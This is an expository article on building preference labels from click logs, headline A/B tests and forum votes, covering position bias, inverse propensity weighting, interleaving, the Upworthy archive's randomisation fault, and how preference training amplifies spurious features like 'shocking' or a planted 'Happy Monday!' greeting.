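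Suppose results A and B each appear 1,000 times. Users examine A's position 80% of the time and B's position 20% of the time. A gets 40 clicks and B gets 20, so the raw click rates are 4% and 2%, and a label based on them would favour A. But about 800 users examined A and about 200 examined B. Dividing clicks by examinations gives a relevance of 40/800 = 5% for A and 20/200 = 10% for B, so the corrected label favours B.

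Inverse propensity weighting does the same calculation one click at a time. The propensity here is pₖ, the probability that the log captures a user's opinion of the result. Each click counts as 1/pₖ clicks, so a click on A counts as 1.25 and a click on B as 5. The weighted totals are 50 and 100, or 5% and 10% of the 1,000 showings. The method works on average because the expected value of a weighted click is

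(pₖ × r) / pₖ = r.

This requires pₖ to be above zero, which is the overlap condition again. If nobody examines a position, no weight can recover what users think of the results there.

The weights also remove the need to interpret missing clicks. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel train a ranking system by comparing each clicked result with all the other candidates for the query, including those below it, and multiplying the loss by 1/pₖ. In the earlier example, the 900 clicks on A would count in its favour. Accidental clicks don't change the final order if users who examine a relevant result are more likely to click on it than those who examine an irrelevant one, and if these probabilities are the same at every position. Trust bias can violate the second condition, because users may click on a poor result at the top that they would have ignored further down.

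### Estimating the propensities

Accurate weights require accurate estimates of pₖ. The most direct way to get them is to move results at random. Before showing a page, the search engine swaps the top result with the result at a randomly chosen position. The same document then appears sometimes at the top and sometimes lower down, so a change in its click rate must come from its position. If users click the documents originally ranked first on 30% of showings in first place and 6% of showings in fifth place, they examine fifth place one-fifth as often as first place.

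Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change the order of the results. The ratios also account for part of the trust bias if being first multiplies every result's click rate by the same amount. The method can't account for trust that helps bad results more than good ones.

Errors in the propensities can reverse a label. In the example with 40 and 20 clicks, B wins as long as users examine its position less than half as often as A's. If the true examination rates are 80% for A and 50% for B, instead of 80% and 20%, then B's relevance is only 4% and A should have won.

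Underestimating a small propensity is worse than overestimating it, because the weight 1/pₖ grows quickly as pₖ approaches zero. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, weights based on overestimates still gave better rankings than no correction, while underestimates could do harm.

Very small propensities make estimates unreliable even when the propensities are correct. Suppose users examine a position 1% of the time and the result there has a relevance of 5%. The expected number of clicks in 1,000 showings is 0.5. There is a 61% chance of no clicks, which gives an estimated relevance of zero. A single click counts as 100 and gives an estimate of 10%, and two clicks give 20%. The estimate is right on average, but in a test of this size it is always off by at least five percentage points.

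One remedy is clipping, which raises any propensity below a chosen threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a click in this example counts as 10 instead of 100. The estimate varies much less, but its average falls to 0.5%, a tenth of the true value. Doubly robust estimation, which combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, can also reduce the variation. In the simulations, systems trained on small logs did better with no correction than with unclipped weights, and clipping helped. On large logs, the weighted system kept improving and approached the quality of one trained on complete expert ratings, while the uncorrected system hardly improved.

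A single set of propensities also treats all users alike. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Yan and Wen, 2025) points out that existing corrections usually assume an "average" user, although people search and browse differently. If those who scroll furthest also have unusual tastes, the average weight gives their clicks too much influence. The paper proposes weights that take the user into account and tests them on two partly simulated datasets and one real one.

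### When the log contains no random swaps

Random swaps make some pages worse, so companies often try to estimate position effects and relevance together from ordinary logs. A popular method trains two neural networks at once. One scores the result's content and the other scores its position. The sum of the two scores predicts the click. The company then ranks results using only the content score.

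*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when this can work. If every result appears in only one position, the method can raise all the content scores at that position and lower the position score by the same amount without changing any predicted click. The example with A and B has the same problem. Their click rates of 4% and 2% fit examination rates of 80% and 20%, which make B better. They fit equally well if both examination rates are 80%, which gives relevances of 5% and 2.5% and makes A better. The log alone can't show which label is right.

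The two effects can be separated if enough results have appeared in more than one position to link all the positions through a chain of shared results. They can also be separated if results with similar features appear in different positions and the network gives similar results similar scores. This second condition is harder to meet with more features, because close matches become rarer.

A confounder can remain even then. Suppose the old ranking system used information that the new model doesn't have, such as a business rule that promotes certain pages. Those pages get more clicks partly because users like them, but the new model, which has only their high position to go on, may attribute the extra clicks to that position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke simulated this by letting the old system use 136 features and the new model only 100 of them. The estimated position effects were wrong, and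 the error grew as the old system's rankings became less random. When the new model could represent users' behaviour exactly, and the effect of position could be separated from that of users' liking for a page, the old system's choices made no difference.

### Showing two rankings to the same user

Interleaving avoids most of these problems by mixing two rankings into one list, so the same user chooses between results from both. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb does this.

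Suppose the current system ranks five listings as a, b, c, d, e, and a new system ranks them as b, c, a, f, g. A coin flip decides which system goes first, and here it is the current one. The systems' first choices, a and b, differ, so they go into the list in that order as a competing pair. Both systems' next available choice is c, so c goes in, but clicks on it don't count for either system. The current system then adds d. The new system ranks a next, but a is already in the list, so it adds f. The user sees a, b, c, d, f.

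If the user books b, the new system wins that pair. The coin gives each system the same chance of having its listing first, so position favours neither on average, and nobody needs to estimate a propensity. Airbnb counts each system's wins for each user, then compares how many users favoured each system.

Interleaving comes closer to measuring a true pairwise preference than an A/B test, which compares group averages, because each person sees options from both systems and picks between them. Differences between people, such as how likely they are to book anything, also largely cancel out. Zhang and colleagues report that interleaving needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. When they tested a deliberately bad system that moved a random listing to the top, interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of users, while the A/B test took weeks.

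Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel used interleaving to test their propensity weights on a live search engine for scientific articles. They estimated the propensities from seven days of random swaps and trained on 21 days of clicks. The weighted system beat the existing hand-tuned one on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. It also beat a system trained on the same clicks without weights on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that the weighting helped, because users' choices decided the winner, but it comes from one specialised search engine with little traffic.

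An interleaved comparison can still wrongly predict what would happen if a company launched one of the systems. Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving experiments with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same systems. The two methods agreed on the direction 82% of the time, and their measured effects had a correlation of 0.6. Noise in both kinds of test probably explains some of the disagreement, but one case had a clearer cause. A new system gave up some of the listings that users were most likely to book to serve another goal. Bookings stayed about the same in the A/B test, but the new system lost badly in the interleaved test because users saw the old system's more attractive listings next to the new system's and chose those.

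Both results could be correct, because the two methods estimate different quantities. The A/B test measured how many people book when they see only the new list, and interleaving measured which listing they choose when they see both. Interleaving deliberately breaks the condition that one arm must not affect outcomes in the other. Its result can show which of two options people prefer, but a company that will show only one option needs to know how people respond to it alone.

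Airbnb's alternative shows each user only one ranking but computes the other in the background. If the user books a listing, the company checks which ranking placed it higher. This avoids putting the two systems' listings side by side. The results had a similar correlation with A/B tests, 0.65 across 30 experiments. But the hidden ranking can use what the user did in response to the visible one, which may give it an unfair advantage.

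### Whether corrections work on real logs

Most evidence for click corrections comes from simulations in which researchers generate the clicks themselves and so know the right answer. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several corrections on real logs from Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and compared the resulting rankings with expert ratings for 6,985 queries.

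Four ways of estimating position bias gave similar answers, all showing that users strongly favoured the top results. Correcting for this bias made predictions of clicks more accurate, but it improved the rankings only slightly, if at all, and sometimes made them worse. BM25, a standard formula that matches the words in a query with those on a page, agreed with the experts better than any model trained on clicks.

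The researchers also trained language models from scratch on the clicks. The table shows how well the models' rankings matched the expert ratings. Higher scores are better, and a random order scores about 6.7.

| Training method | No correction | Propensity weights | Jointly learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Compare results on the same page | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

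Propensity weighting made both kinds of model worse, and one of them ranked results worse than a random order would. Comparing results on the same page helped far more than any correction. This fits the earlier finding that clicks are more reliable for judging one result against another than for judging a result on its own.

Later work on the same logs has found broadly similar results. *RewardRank* (2025) trained on whether a results page got any click, and scored 8.42. The best uncorrected method in its comparison scored 8.23, while two methods with propensity weights scored 7.43 and 7.88. The uncorrected method also used a different training loss from the weighted methods, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

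The Baidu results don't prove that the corrected labels are wrong. Experts may disagree with users about which pages are useful. The experts also rated pages from the top 1,000 candidates, while the click data covered only the top ten, so the models had to score many pages unlike those they had trained on. And the position swaps in the log were probably not random, which could distort the propensities.

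Better click prediction doesn't prove that the labels are right either. A model can predict clicks well by learning that people click on the top result, without learning which result they would choose if both were in the same place. Only random changes in position test that choice directly, and the Baidu comparison had none. A company that wants preference labels from search logs should run at least a small swap experiment, even if most of its training data comes from ordinary traffic.

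Knowing how uncertain each correction is would also help. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that existing work offers no guarantee about how much any remaining bias harms the ranking. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) estimates a range of plausible values for each propensity and each relevance, instead of a single number. In simulated searches with five positions, these ranges were centred near the true propensities, while the usual method underestimated the first three. But there is no standard way to check whether such ranges are the right width, so the researchers had to judge this by eye.

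## News headlines and email subject lines: labels from tests meant to be random

Search logs rarely contain random variation in what users see, whereas headline tests create it on purpose. The largest public collection of such tests comes from Upworthy, the news site that ran the superhero headlines. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of every test the site ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. It covers 32,487 tests with 150,817 arms, 538,272,878 assignments of a reader to an arm, and 8,182,674 clicks. In about a fifth of the tests, however, readers probably weren't assigned to headlines at random, and nobody noticed for about ten years.

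### From a headline test to a preference pair

For each article, Upworthy's editors made several "packages", each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short excerpt. When a browser requested a page, the site's software picked one package at random and put it on the page as a link to the article. The site ran only one experiment at a time. The log records how many browser sessions received each package and how many of those sessions included a click on it.

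The package sometimes sat at the bottom of the page, so some readers never scrolled far enough to see it. The click rates therefore measure the effect of putting a package on the page, whether or not readers saw it. In search logs, unseen results were the main source of bias. Here, unseen packages only lower the click rates, because random assignment gives every arm the same mix of readers who scroll and readers who don't.

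Ye and colleagues reproduce a test of three headlines about gas drilling in New York:

| Headline | Showings | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
| "How YOU Can Help New York… In Under 5 Minutes" | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
| "Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And…" | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |

Three headlines make three pairs. A standard test for a difference between two proportions gives p = 0.008 for Yoko Ono against the water supply, 0.052 for Yoko Ono against the five minutes, and 0.47 for the five minutes against the water supply. At the 5% level, only the first pair yields a label. A developer who labelled every pair by its observed order would get three labels, one of them based on a difference of four clicks.

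A label reflects the words alone only if both packages also have the same image, but Upworthy's editors rarely tried every combination of headline and image. A test with four headlines and two images might use only four of the eight possible packages, so some headlines appear with only one image. The archive doesn't contain the images, but it gives each one a code, so an analyst can limit comparisons to packages from the same test with the same code. Ye and colleagues instead removed all the image tests, which left 17,681 tests of 77,245 headlines.

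The archive also has a column named "winner", which records the package the editors chose to publish. They sometimes chose one that had not performed best, so labels should come from the counts instead.

Even the counts are less reliable than they look, because editors had no fixed sample size. They watched the results on a dashboard and stopped a test when they were satisfied. Stopping early on a good result makes false winners more likely. Suppose two headlines are equally good, and an editor checks the test five times at equal intervals, stopping as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false winner is then about 14%, rather than the 5% expected from a single check. Upworthy's dashboard showed the company's own measure of success, whose formula changed over time, so nobody can say how large this problem was.

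### The randomisation fault

In about 2023, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson told the archive's creators that some tests had arms of suspiciously unequal size. Matias, who co-led the archive, says the team had interviewed Upworthy's engineers, read the code that assigned packages and run simulations before publishing the archive, and had found nothing wrong. He says that when the team plotted the tests most at risk after the warning, they saw that the problem started in June 2013 and ended in January 2014.

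Their best explanation is a misconfigured web cache, an outside service that stores copies of pages so that a site can cope with bursts of traffic. Upworthy's own software was still choosing packages at random, but the cache apparently fetched a page with one package on it and served that copy to everyone until it expired. It then fetched a new copy with the next package. Readers who visited during the same period therefore all saw the same headline.

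The timing of the imbalance supports this theory. If the cache was at fault, the size of a test's imbalance should depend on when the article appeared relative to when the cached copy expired, and the imbalance did vary with the hour of publication. The cause remains a hypothesis, because nobody has the cache's old settings and the engineers couldn't recall a change that would explain it. In their 2024 *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues flagged all 7,004 tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, or 22% of the total, and advised researchers to leave them out of any causal analysis.

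Showing headlines in blocks of time can make time a confounder, because the audience changes from hour to hour. Upworthy's staff believed that when an article about a celebrity spread on social media, that celebrity's admirers briefly made up most of the audience for any test then running. If the cache showed headline A during that hour and headline B during the next, the label would be based on admirers' responses to A and other readers' responses to B.

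Suppose two equally good headlines get 3,000 showings each, with an average click rate of 1.5%. With proper randomisation, 5% of such tests produce a significant difference by chance. But suppose the cache shows each headline in eight separate blocks, and readers' general willingness to click varies between blocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Sampling noise alone gives the observed difference a standard deviation of 0.31 points, and variation between blocks contributes 0.25 points. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.31² + 0.25²) = 0.40 points, and about 12% of tests produce a significant difference.

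Extra traffic makes this worse. With ten times as many readers in the same blocks, sampling noise shrinks but block noise doesn't, and about 47% of tests produce a false winner. The significance test assumes 30,000 independent readers per headline, but the cache made only eight assignments for each.

### Testing for a sample ratio mismatch

A sample ratio mismatch is a gap between the share of traffic that each arm should have received and the share it did receive. Each Upworthy package had the same chance of appearing, so the arms of a test should be about equal. A chi-square test checks whether chance could explain the gaps:

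χ² = sum over arms of (observed − expected)² / expected.

The three arms of the New York test have 8,048 showings in total, so each should have about 2,682.7. The gaps are −7.7, −43.7 and +51.3, which gives

χ² = 0.02 + 0.71 + 0.98 = 1.71.

With three arms, the probability of a χ² value at least this large under proper randomisation is exp(−χ²/2), or 42%, so the arm sizes give no reason for concern.

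If the same 8,048 showings had split into 2,400, 2,700 and 2,948, the arms might still look roughly equal on a dashboard. But χ² would be 56.1, and the probability of a split at least this uneven under equal random assignment would be less than one in a trillion. When software assigns thousands of readers one at a time, an arm of this size seldom ends up more than about 85 showings from its expected total. When a cache assigns readers hundreds at a time, the difference can easily be larger.

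An analyst who checks a whole archive needs a strict threshold. At the 5% level, about 1,600 of 32,487 properly randomised tests would fail by chance, compared with about 32 at the 0.1% level. Dates can also help distinguish chance failures from faulty randomisation, because chance failures would be scattered over the whole archive, whereas Upworthy's clustered within 200 days.

A test can pass this check and still be confounded. If the cache had shown each headline to exactly 2,000 people, one in the morning and the other in the evening, χ² would be zero. This is a good reason to drop every test from the period, as the correction recommends, and not only those with unequal arms. Analysts also could not repair the flagged tests by comparing headlines hour by hour, because the archive has only totals for each arm. Even with hourly data there would be no overlap, since everyone within a block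 saw the same headline.

### Why earlier findings survived

Matias contacted seven teams that had published causal research based on the archive, and they repeated their analyses without the flagged tests. One team had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found that negative emotion words and longer headlines increased clicks, while words such as "we" reduced them. Another had analysed 22,743 tests and also found that negative words attracted readers. Excluding the flagged tests barely changed either team's results.

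Matias suggests that the findings held because 78% of the tests were unaffected. Averaging is probably another reason. These studies estimated the average effect of a kind of word over thousands of tests, and the cache is unlikely to have shown negative headlines systematically at better hours. Errors that favoured the negative headline in some tests would therefore tend to cancel errors against it in others. A single preference label depends entirely on one test, so no other test can offset its error.

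For a model trained on thousands of these labels, the errors should act mostly as random noise. Even if a fifth of the labels from the flagged period were reversed, they would make up only about 4% of all labels. Errors at that rate would probably lower every method's measured accuracy a little without changing which method did best.

Still, developers have little excuse for keeping the flagged tests, since a documented column in the Upworthy Research Archive marks them. Jung and An dropped them, but Ye and colleagues apparently did not, since they start from all 32,487 tests and describe removing only those that tested images. Two other projects that trained language models on the archive, described below, also don't mention excluding the flagged tests.

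### Models trained on the tests

Ye and colleagues asked whether a language model could replace headline tests. They trained on 12,376 tests and measured how often each method picked the headline with the highest click rate in 3,263 others:

| Method | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.0% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, shown two solved examples | 40.0% |
| Linear regression on numerical representations of the text | 46.3% |
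| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on the tests | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the tests | 48.8% |

Ye and colleagues also gave people pairs of headlines whose click rates differed significantly. Their answers were no better than guesses.

Jung and An report a higher score, 86.5%, for one of their trained models, but on the easier task of choosing between two headlines with clearly different click rates. When they asked the same model to pick the best headline in a whole test, it was right 46.1% of the time, about the same as the models of Ye and colleagues. A typical test has four headlines, often with similar click rates, and the one with the most clicks may have won by chance. Even a model that predicted every headline's true click rate exactly would therefore miss many of the recorded winners.

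Training on the labels gives models information they otherwise lack. Before training, Jung and An's 8-billion-parameter model picked the winner of a clear pair only 53.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model that Jung and An did not fine-tune on the tests, was right 72.1% of the time. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% after training. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model tended, for example, to choose headlines with question marks, although readers clicked on these less often.

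Predictions alone were not good enough to replace testing, so Ye and colleagues combined the two in a system called LOLA. It treats a model's prediction as if it came from earlier views, so a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 10 clicks from 1,000 imaginary views. As real clicks arrive, the system gives more views to headlines that are doing well or have little data so far. In simulations based on Upworthy's data, LOLA beat running an ordinary A/B test and then publishing the winner by 8–9% when traffic was limited and by 4–5% when traffic was higher.

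Adaptive systems like this one can produce bad labels if an analyst compares the headlines' raw click rates. LOLA is built on the assumption that each headline's click rate stays constant. Suppose instead that readers click on either of two headlines, A and B, 1% of the time on Monday and 2% of the time on Tuesday. On Monday each headline gets 1,000 views. On Tuesday the system happens to give A 1,800 of the 2,000 views. A gets 46 clicks from 2,800 views (1.64%) and B gets 14 from 1,200 (1.17%), so A appears to win although the headlines are equally good.

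Inverse propensity weighting corrects this, as it did for search results. The propensity here is the probability that the system would show that headline at that moment. A's clicks become 10/0.5 + 36/0.9 = 60, and B's become 10/0.5 + 4/0.1 = 60. Dividing by the 4,000 total views gives each headline a click rate of 1.5%. The correction works only if the company has recorded the probabilities.

In *Causal Alignment*, Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra used the results of A/B tests of marketing content to fine-tune a language model that writes new content. Lee describes the model as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it should turn a company's existing content into content that performs better. According to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), the model's email subject lines got higher click rates than lines written by people. Writing new texts is a more demanding use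 of the labels than ranking existing headlines, because nobody has tested the texts the model produces.

### Learning from texts that had no rival

Companies also run A/A tests, in which both groups see the same text, to check their systems and measure how much results vary by chance. Such a test gives a click rate for one headline but no preference label, because there is no second headline to compare it with. In *Combining A/A Data and LLMs for Improved Content Evaluation*, Shankar and Fiterau propose a way to train on this data.

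Their method sorts headlines into one group with high click rates and another with low click rates, even though the headlines belong to different articles. The model gives each headline a score based on how much more likely the headline has become since training began, as in direct preference optimisation. Training then pushes the scores of the high-click group above those of the low-click group as a whole. Write F₊(t) and F₋(t) for the share of scores at or below t in the high-click and low-click groups. The goal is that, for every threshold s,

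∫ F₊(t) dt ≤ ∫ F₋(t) dt, with both integrals running from −∞ to s.

Each integral equals the average amount by which the scores in that group fall short of s. If the high-click scores are 1 and 3 and the low-click scores are 0 and 2, the average shortfall from a threshold of 2 is 0.5 in the high-click group and 1 in the low-click group, so the condition holds at that threshold. Economists call the condition second-order stochastic dominance, which means that anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk would choose the first group.

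Shankar and Fiterau had no real A/A data, so they simulated it with Upworthy's tests. They kept some tests as ordinary pairs and used only one randomly chosen headline from each of the others. When few pairs were available, adding the single headlines raised accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points. The gain was much smaller with BERT, an older and smaller language model.

The method loses the main advantage of an A/B test, because a headline can enter the high-click group due to its article's popularity or that day's audience. Training on one headline per test therefore has the same weakness as training on historical logs. The simulation may also have made the method look better than it would on real A/A tests. Shankar and Fiterau used only headlines whose click rates differed significantly, at the 10% level, from those of rival headlines, and real A/A tests have no rival headlines to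 make this selection possible.

### How "shocking" spread

A model can learn from valid labels and still write bad headlines. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, the share of a language model's headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on headline tests. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), which uses Upworthy's tests, appears to describe the same project. In that paper, ordinary direct preference optimisation made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common and eliminated many rarer words.

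The mathematics of preference training shows how a modest advantage could have such a large effect. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of each text is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the score and β is the penalty strength. Suppose the word "shocking" adds the same amount, r, to the score of any headline. Training then multiplies the odds that a headline contains it by exp(r/β). Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds by 110, which requires r/β = 4.7. With β = 0.1, a common choice, r is only 0.47. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is the score advantage of a word that wins 62% of its comparisons.

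A word that won 62% of its tests could therefore appear in almost half of the headlines, even though every label was correct. Raising β to 0.5 would limit the word to about 1.8% of headlines, but would also weaken everything else the model learned from the tests.

The 62% may not hold for the new headlines. Editors choose a word like "shocking" for articles they think it suits, so the tests measured its effect on those articles. The model may also use it where it doesn't suit, such as in a headline about a library's opening hours. The tests also measured the effect when the word was rare. If it appears in nearly half of a site's headlines, readers may stop noticing it or stop trusting the site. An A/B test of two headlines can't detect this, because it changes one link and nothing else that people read.

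Upworthy's history shows how the value of a headline style can change once it spreads. According to Matias and colleagues, other publishers imitated its headlines, and in 2015 one of its founders apologised, saying "we kind of broke the internet last year". In 2016 Facebook changed its ranking system to make content in that style less visible. A style that won tests in 2013 could then have reached fewer people, even though the test results were still correct.

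Optimising a click predictor can also make headlines less accurate. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) describes a headline generator trained to increase predicted clicks while meeting a quality standard. When the researchers removed the quality standard, the predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, the highest of any version they tried, but the headlines often no longer matched the articles. The score was a model's prediction, so it doesn't show that real readers would have clicked more often.

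Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, set out two conditions that such predictions must meet to stand in for human responses. The predictions must capture everything about a text that affects the response, and the relationship between predictions and responses must be the same for new texts as for old ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that, on Upworthy's data, unadjusted predictions from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, recovered only 39% of the effect that headlines had on readers. A simple linear correction failed, but flexible statistical models trained on past tests corrected the predictions well enough to match the human effect in tests held back from training.

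That success involved headlines similar to those in the past tests. Researchers can check the two conditions, at least partly, on old experiments, but not on a kind of text that nobody has tried. The conditions also become less plausible the more the new text differs from the old. Preference training makes this problem worse because it moves the model towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the tests.

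### Teaching a model why a headline won

*From What Works to Why It Works* proposes giving the model explanations as well as labels. A reasoning model is given small batches of winning and losing headlines and generates possible reasons why the winners won, which might be that they left a question open, focused on a central character or included details relevant to the audience. The researchers check whether each explanation improves the generated headlines across the training data, then search for the best combination and include it in the prompt during fine-tuning. This list is meant to control the direction in which the model moves, since β controls only how far it moves.

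The researchers evaluated the method using 23,437 tested headlines. Human judges preferred its output 38% of the time, against 31.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also reduced clickbait and hyperbole and preserved more of the vocabulary, without instructions to do so. Neither penalising clickbait directly nor using explanations written by human experts improved every measure at once. The gains were largest when training data was scarce.

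The judges' preference is modest evidence that the headlines are better, and weaker evidence that readers would click on them. The people in Ye and colleagues' survey couldn't predict which headlines would get more clicks, so a headline that judges like may not get many. The explanations are also less certain than the labels, because two headlines usually differ in several ways and the test doesn't show which difference made one win. A list of plausible explanations may still help by steering the model away from a single word, even if some are wrong.

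A company can also restrict what the model may write. In separate work on marketing content, Lee found that requiring text to match a brand's usual voice improved the trade-off between engagement and safety, and took fewer resources than evaluating safety directly. To find out whether readers click on the generated headlines, a company would need to test them against its editors' headlines in a new randomised experiment. The results would also provide labels for the kind of text the model now writes.

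## Stack Exchange votes and other historical logs: confounding by time and topic

Most online text has never been part of an experiment, but much of it has a score. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, users vote answers up or down, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned these votes into 5.8 million preference labels. Users were not randomly assigned to see particular answers, so the labels lack the protection against confounding that a randomized headline test provides.

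Each answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. The researchers picked two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher one as better. Answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3 and give no label, but answers with 10 and 11 upvotes do, because 11 upvotes score 4.

Askell and colleagues used these labels, along with others from Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits, only for an early stage of training. They then fine-tuned the model on a much smaller set of labels for each task, which could correct some of what it had learned from the votes. They suspected that some unlearning was necessary. A cruder version of the early training, which trained the model to label one answer good and the other bad without ranking them, gave better results after fine-tuning, by about 5 percentage points with 500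 pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) later used votes on a larger scale in *WorldPM*. They trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and used the result in training Alibaba's Qwen models. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 62.8 on a test made from people's choices between chatbot replies, while models trained on the same number of pairs from Quora and Reddit scored 60.2 and 55.1. Forum votes therefore contain some information about what people like elsewhere, but they also reflect factors unrelated to the text.

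### What moves votes besides quality

Suppose two answers are equally good, and each gets an upvote from one in 50 readers. 800 people see the first, posted on a busy Monday, and 400 see the second, posted on a quiet Friday evening. They get 16 and 8 upvotes, which give scores of 4 and 3, so the Monday answer is labelled as better. Doubling the number of readers adds about one point on this scale, whatever the answer's quality.

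Topic causes less confounding here because both answers respond to the same question, so the popularity of its subject mostly cancels out, as an article's appeal does in a headline test. Posting time, the author's reputation and the answer's position on the page don't cancel out, because they differ between answers to the same question.

*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) estimates how much reputation, position and earlier votes affect voting on Stack Exchange. The sites sort answers by votes unless the reader chooses another order, so an early lead moves an answer up the page, where more people see it and vote for it. The effect of earlier votes is therefore hard to separate from the effect of position. It is also hard to separate from the effect of quality, since a good answer attracts votes both early and late.

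To separate these effects, Dev and colleagues used instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that is correlated with the suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no causes with the outcome. An analyst can check the first condition in the data but must argue for the other two.

Compared with the instrumental-variable estimates, ordinary regression overestimated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It underestimated the effect of a gold badge, a mark of the answerer's reputation, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and the effect of an answer's initial position by up to 1.9. A developer who used regression to remove the effect of gold badges from the votes would leave roughly half of it in the labels. These figures are correct only if the instruments are valid, which can't be confirmed from the data.

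Some datasets use posting times to choose which labels to keep. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. According to its description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, earlier comments tend to score higher simply because they get more exposure. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) explains that the researchers kept pairs in which the later comment got more support, so extra time on the page can't explain the difference.

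This rule resembles Joachims' rule for search clicks, which kept a label only when the user had skipped a higher result, and it has a similar weakness. The winner is always the later comment, so any trait of late comments looks like a reason for winning. For example, late commenters may refer to earlier replies or summarise the discussion. A reward model could learn to favour these habits even in a chatbot's reply, where there is no earlier discussion to summarise. The rule also doesn't remove the effect of the author's reputation.

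### The "Happy Monday!" experiment

In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Erfan Loghmani used data from Academia Stack Exchange, a site about university life and work, to test whether a language model can learn a pattern in votes that comes from timing. Answers posted on Mondays had higher scores on average than those posted on Fridays. Traffic seems a likelier explanation than better writing on Mondays, because questions showed the same weekly pattern and their scores rose and fell with their views. The dataset has no view counts for individual answers that could confirm this.

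Answers rarely reveal which day they were written, so Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer. The voters had never seen this greeting, so it could not have affected their votes. Loghmani then trained a small model with 360 million parameters, first using supervised fine-tuning to imitate the forum's answers, then using direct preference optimisation to favour the higher-scoring answer in each of 11,886 pairs. The table shows how often the model used the greeting in its answers to 3,000 new questions.

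| Model | Outputs with "Happy" | Outputs with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 21.2% | 11.8% |

About one in seven answers in the data had the greeting, so imitation should produce roughly 13.7%. Preference training caused the further rise to 21.2%, even though the greeting did not affect anyone's vote.

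The bias in the labels was small. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 51.9%. The formula that explained the spread of "shocking" in headlines shows how even this small bias could have a large effect. The log-odds of a win are ln(958/887) = 0.077. Loghmani set the penalty strength β to 0.1, so training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the greeting by exp(0.077/0.1) = 2.2. That would raise "Happy" from 13.7% to about 25%, somewhat above the observed 21.2%.

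The experiment shows that preference training can amplify a feature that has no connection with quality. It doesn't show that models trained on real Stack Exchange votes have learned anything about Mondays, because Loghmani planted a perfect marker of the day, which real answers lack. A more realistic danger is that a model learns to favour a trait that is common in well-timed answers. For example, people who answer within minutes probably write short answers, and their answers have the most time to collect votes. A model trained on those votes might learn that short answers are better.

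The evidence about votes is also weaker than the reported significance suggests. The increase in "Happy" has a p-value below one in a billion, based on 25 sets of outputs for each method. But those sets came from only five trained models, all trained on the same pairs. The p-value therefore accounts only for random variation in training and generation, and doesn't show that Monday answers would win more often in another sample. A split at least as uneven as 958 to 887 would occur about 10% of the time in 1,845 fair coin tosses.

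Loghmani doesn't report a placebo test, such as adding the same greeting to a random seventh of the answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from Monday's advantage. The share of outputs with "Happy" but not "Monday" rose from about 4.6% to 9.4%, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total increase in "Happy". Some of this may have happened because preference training generally changes how the model opens its answers.

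### How much a log without an experiment is worth

A biased log may still be better than no data. To measure how much better, Loghmani used Upworthy's headline tests, where the right answers were known because the site had properly randomised most of the tests. Loghmani trained one model on pairs of headlines from the same test whose click rates differed significantly, and another on a simulated historical log, which contained one randomly chosen headline from each test and its click rate.

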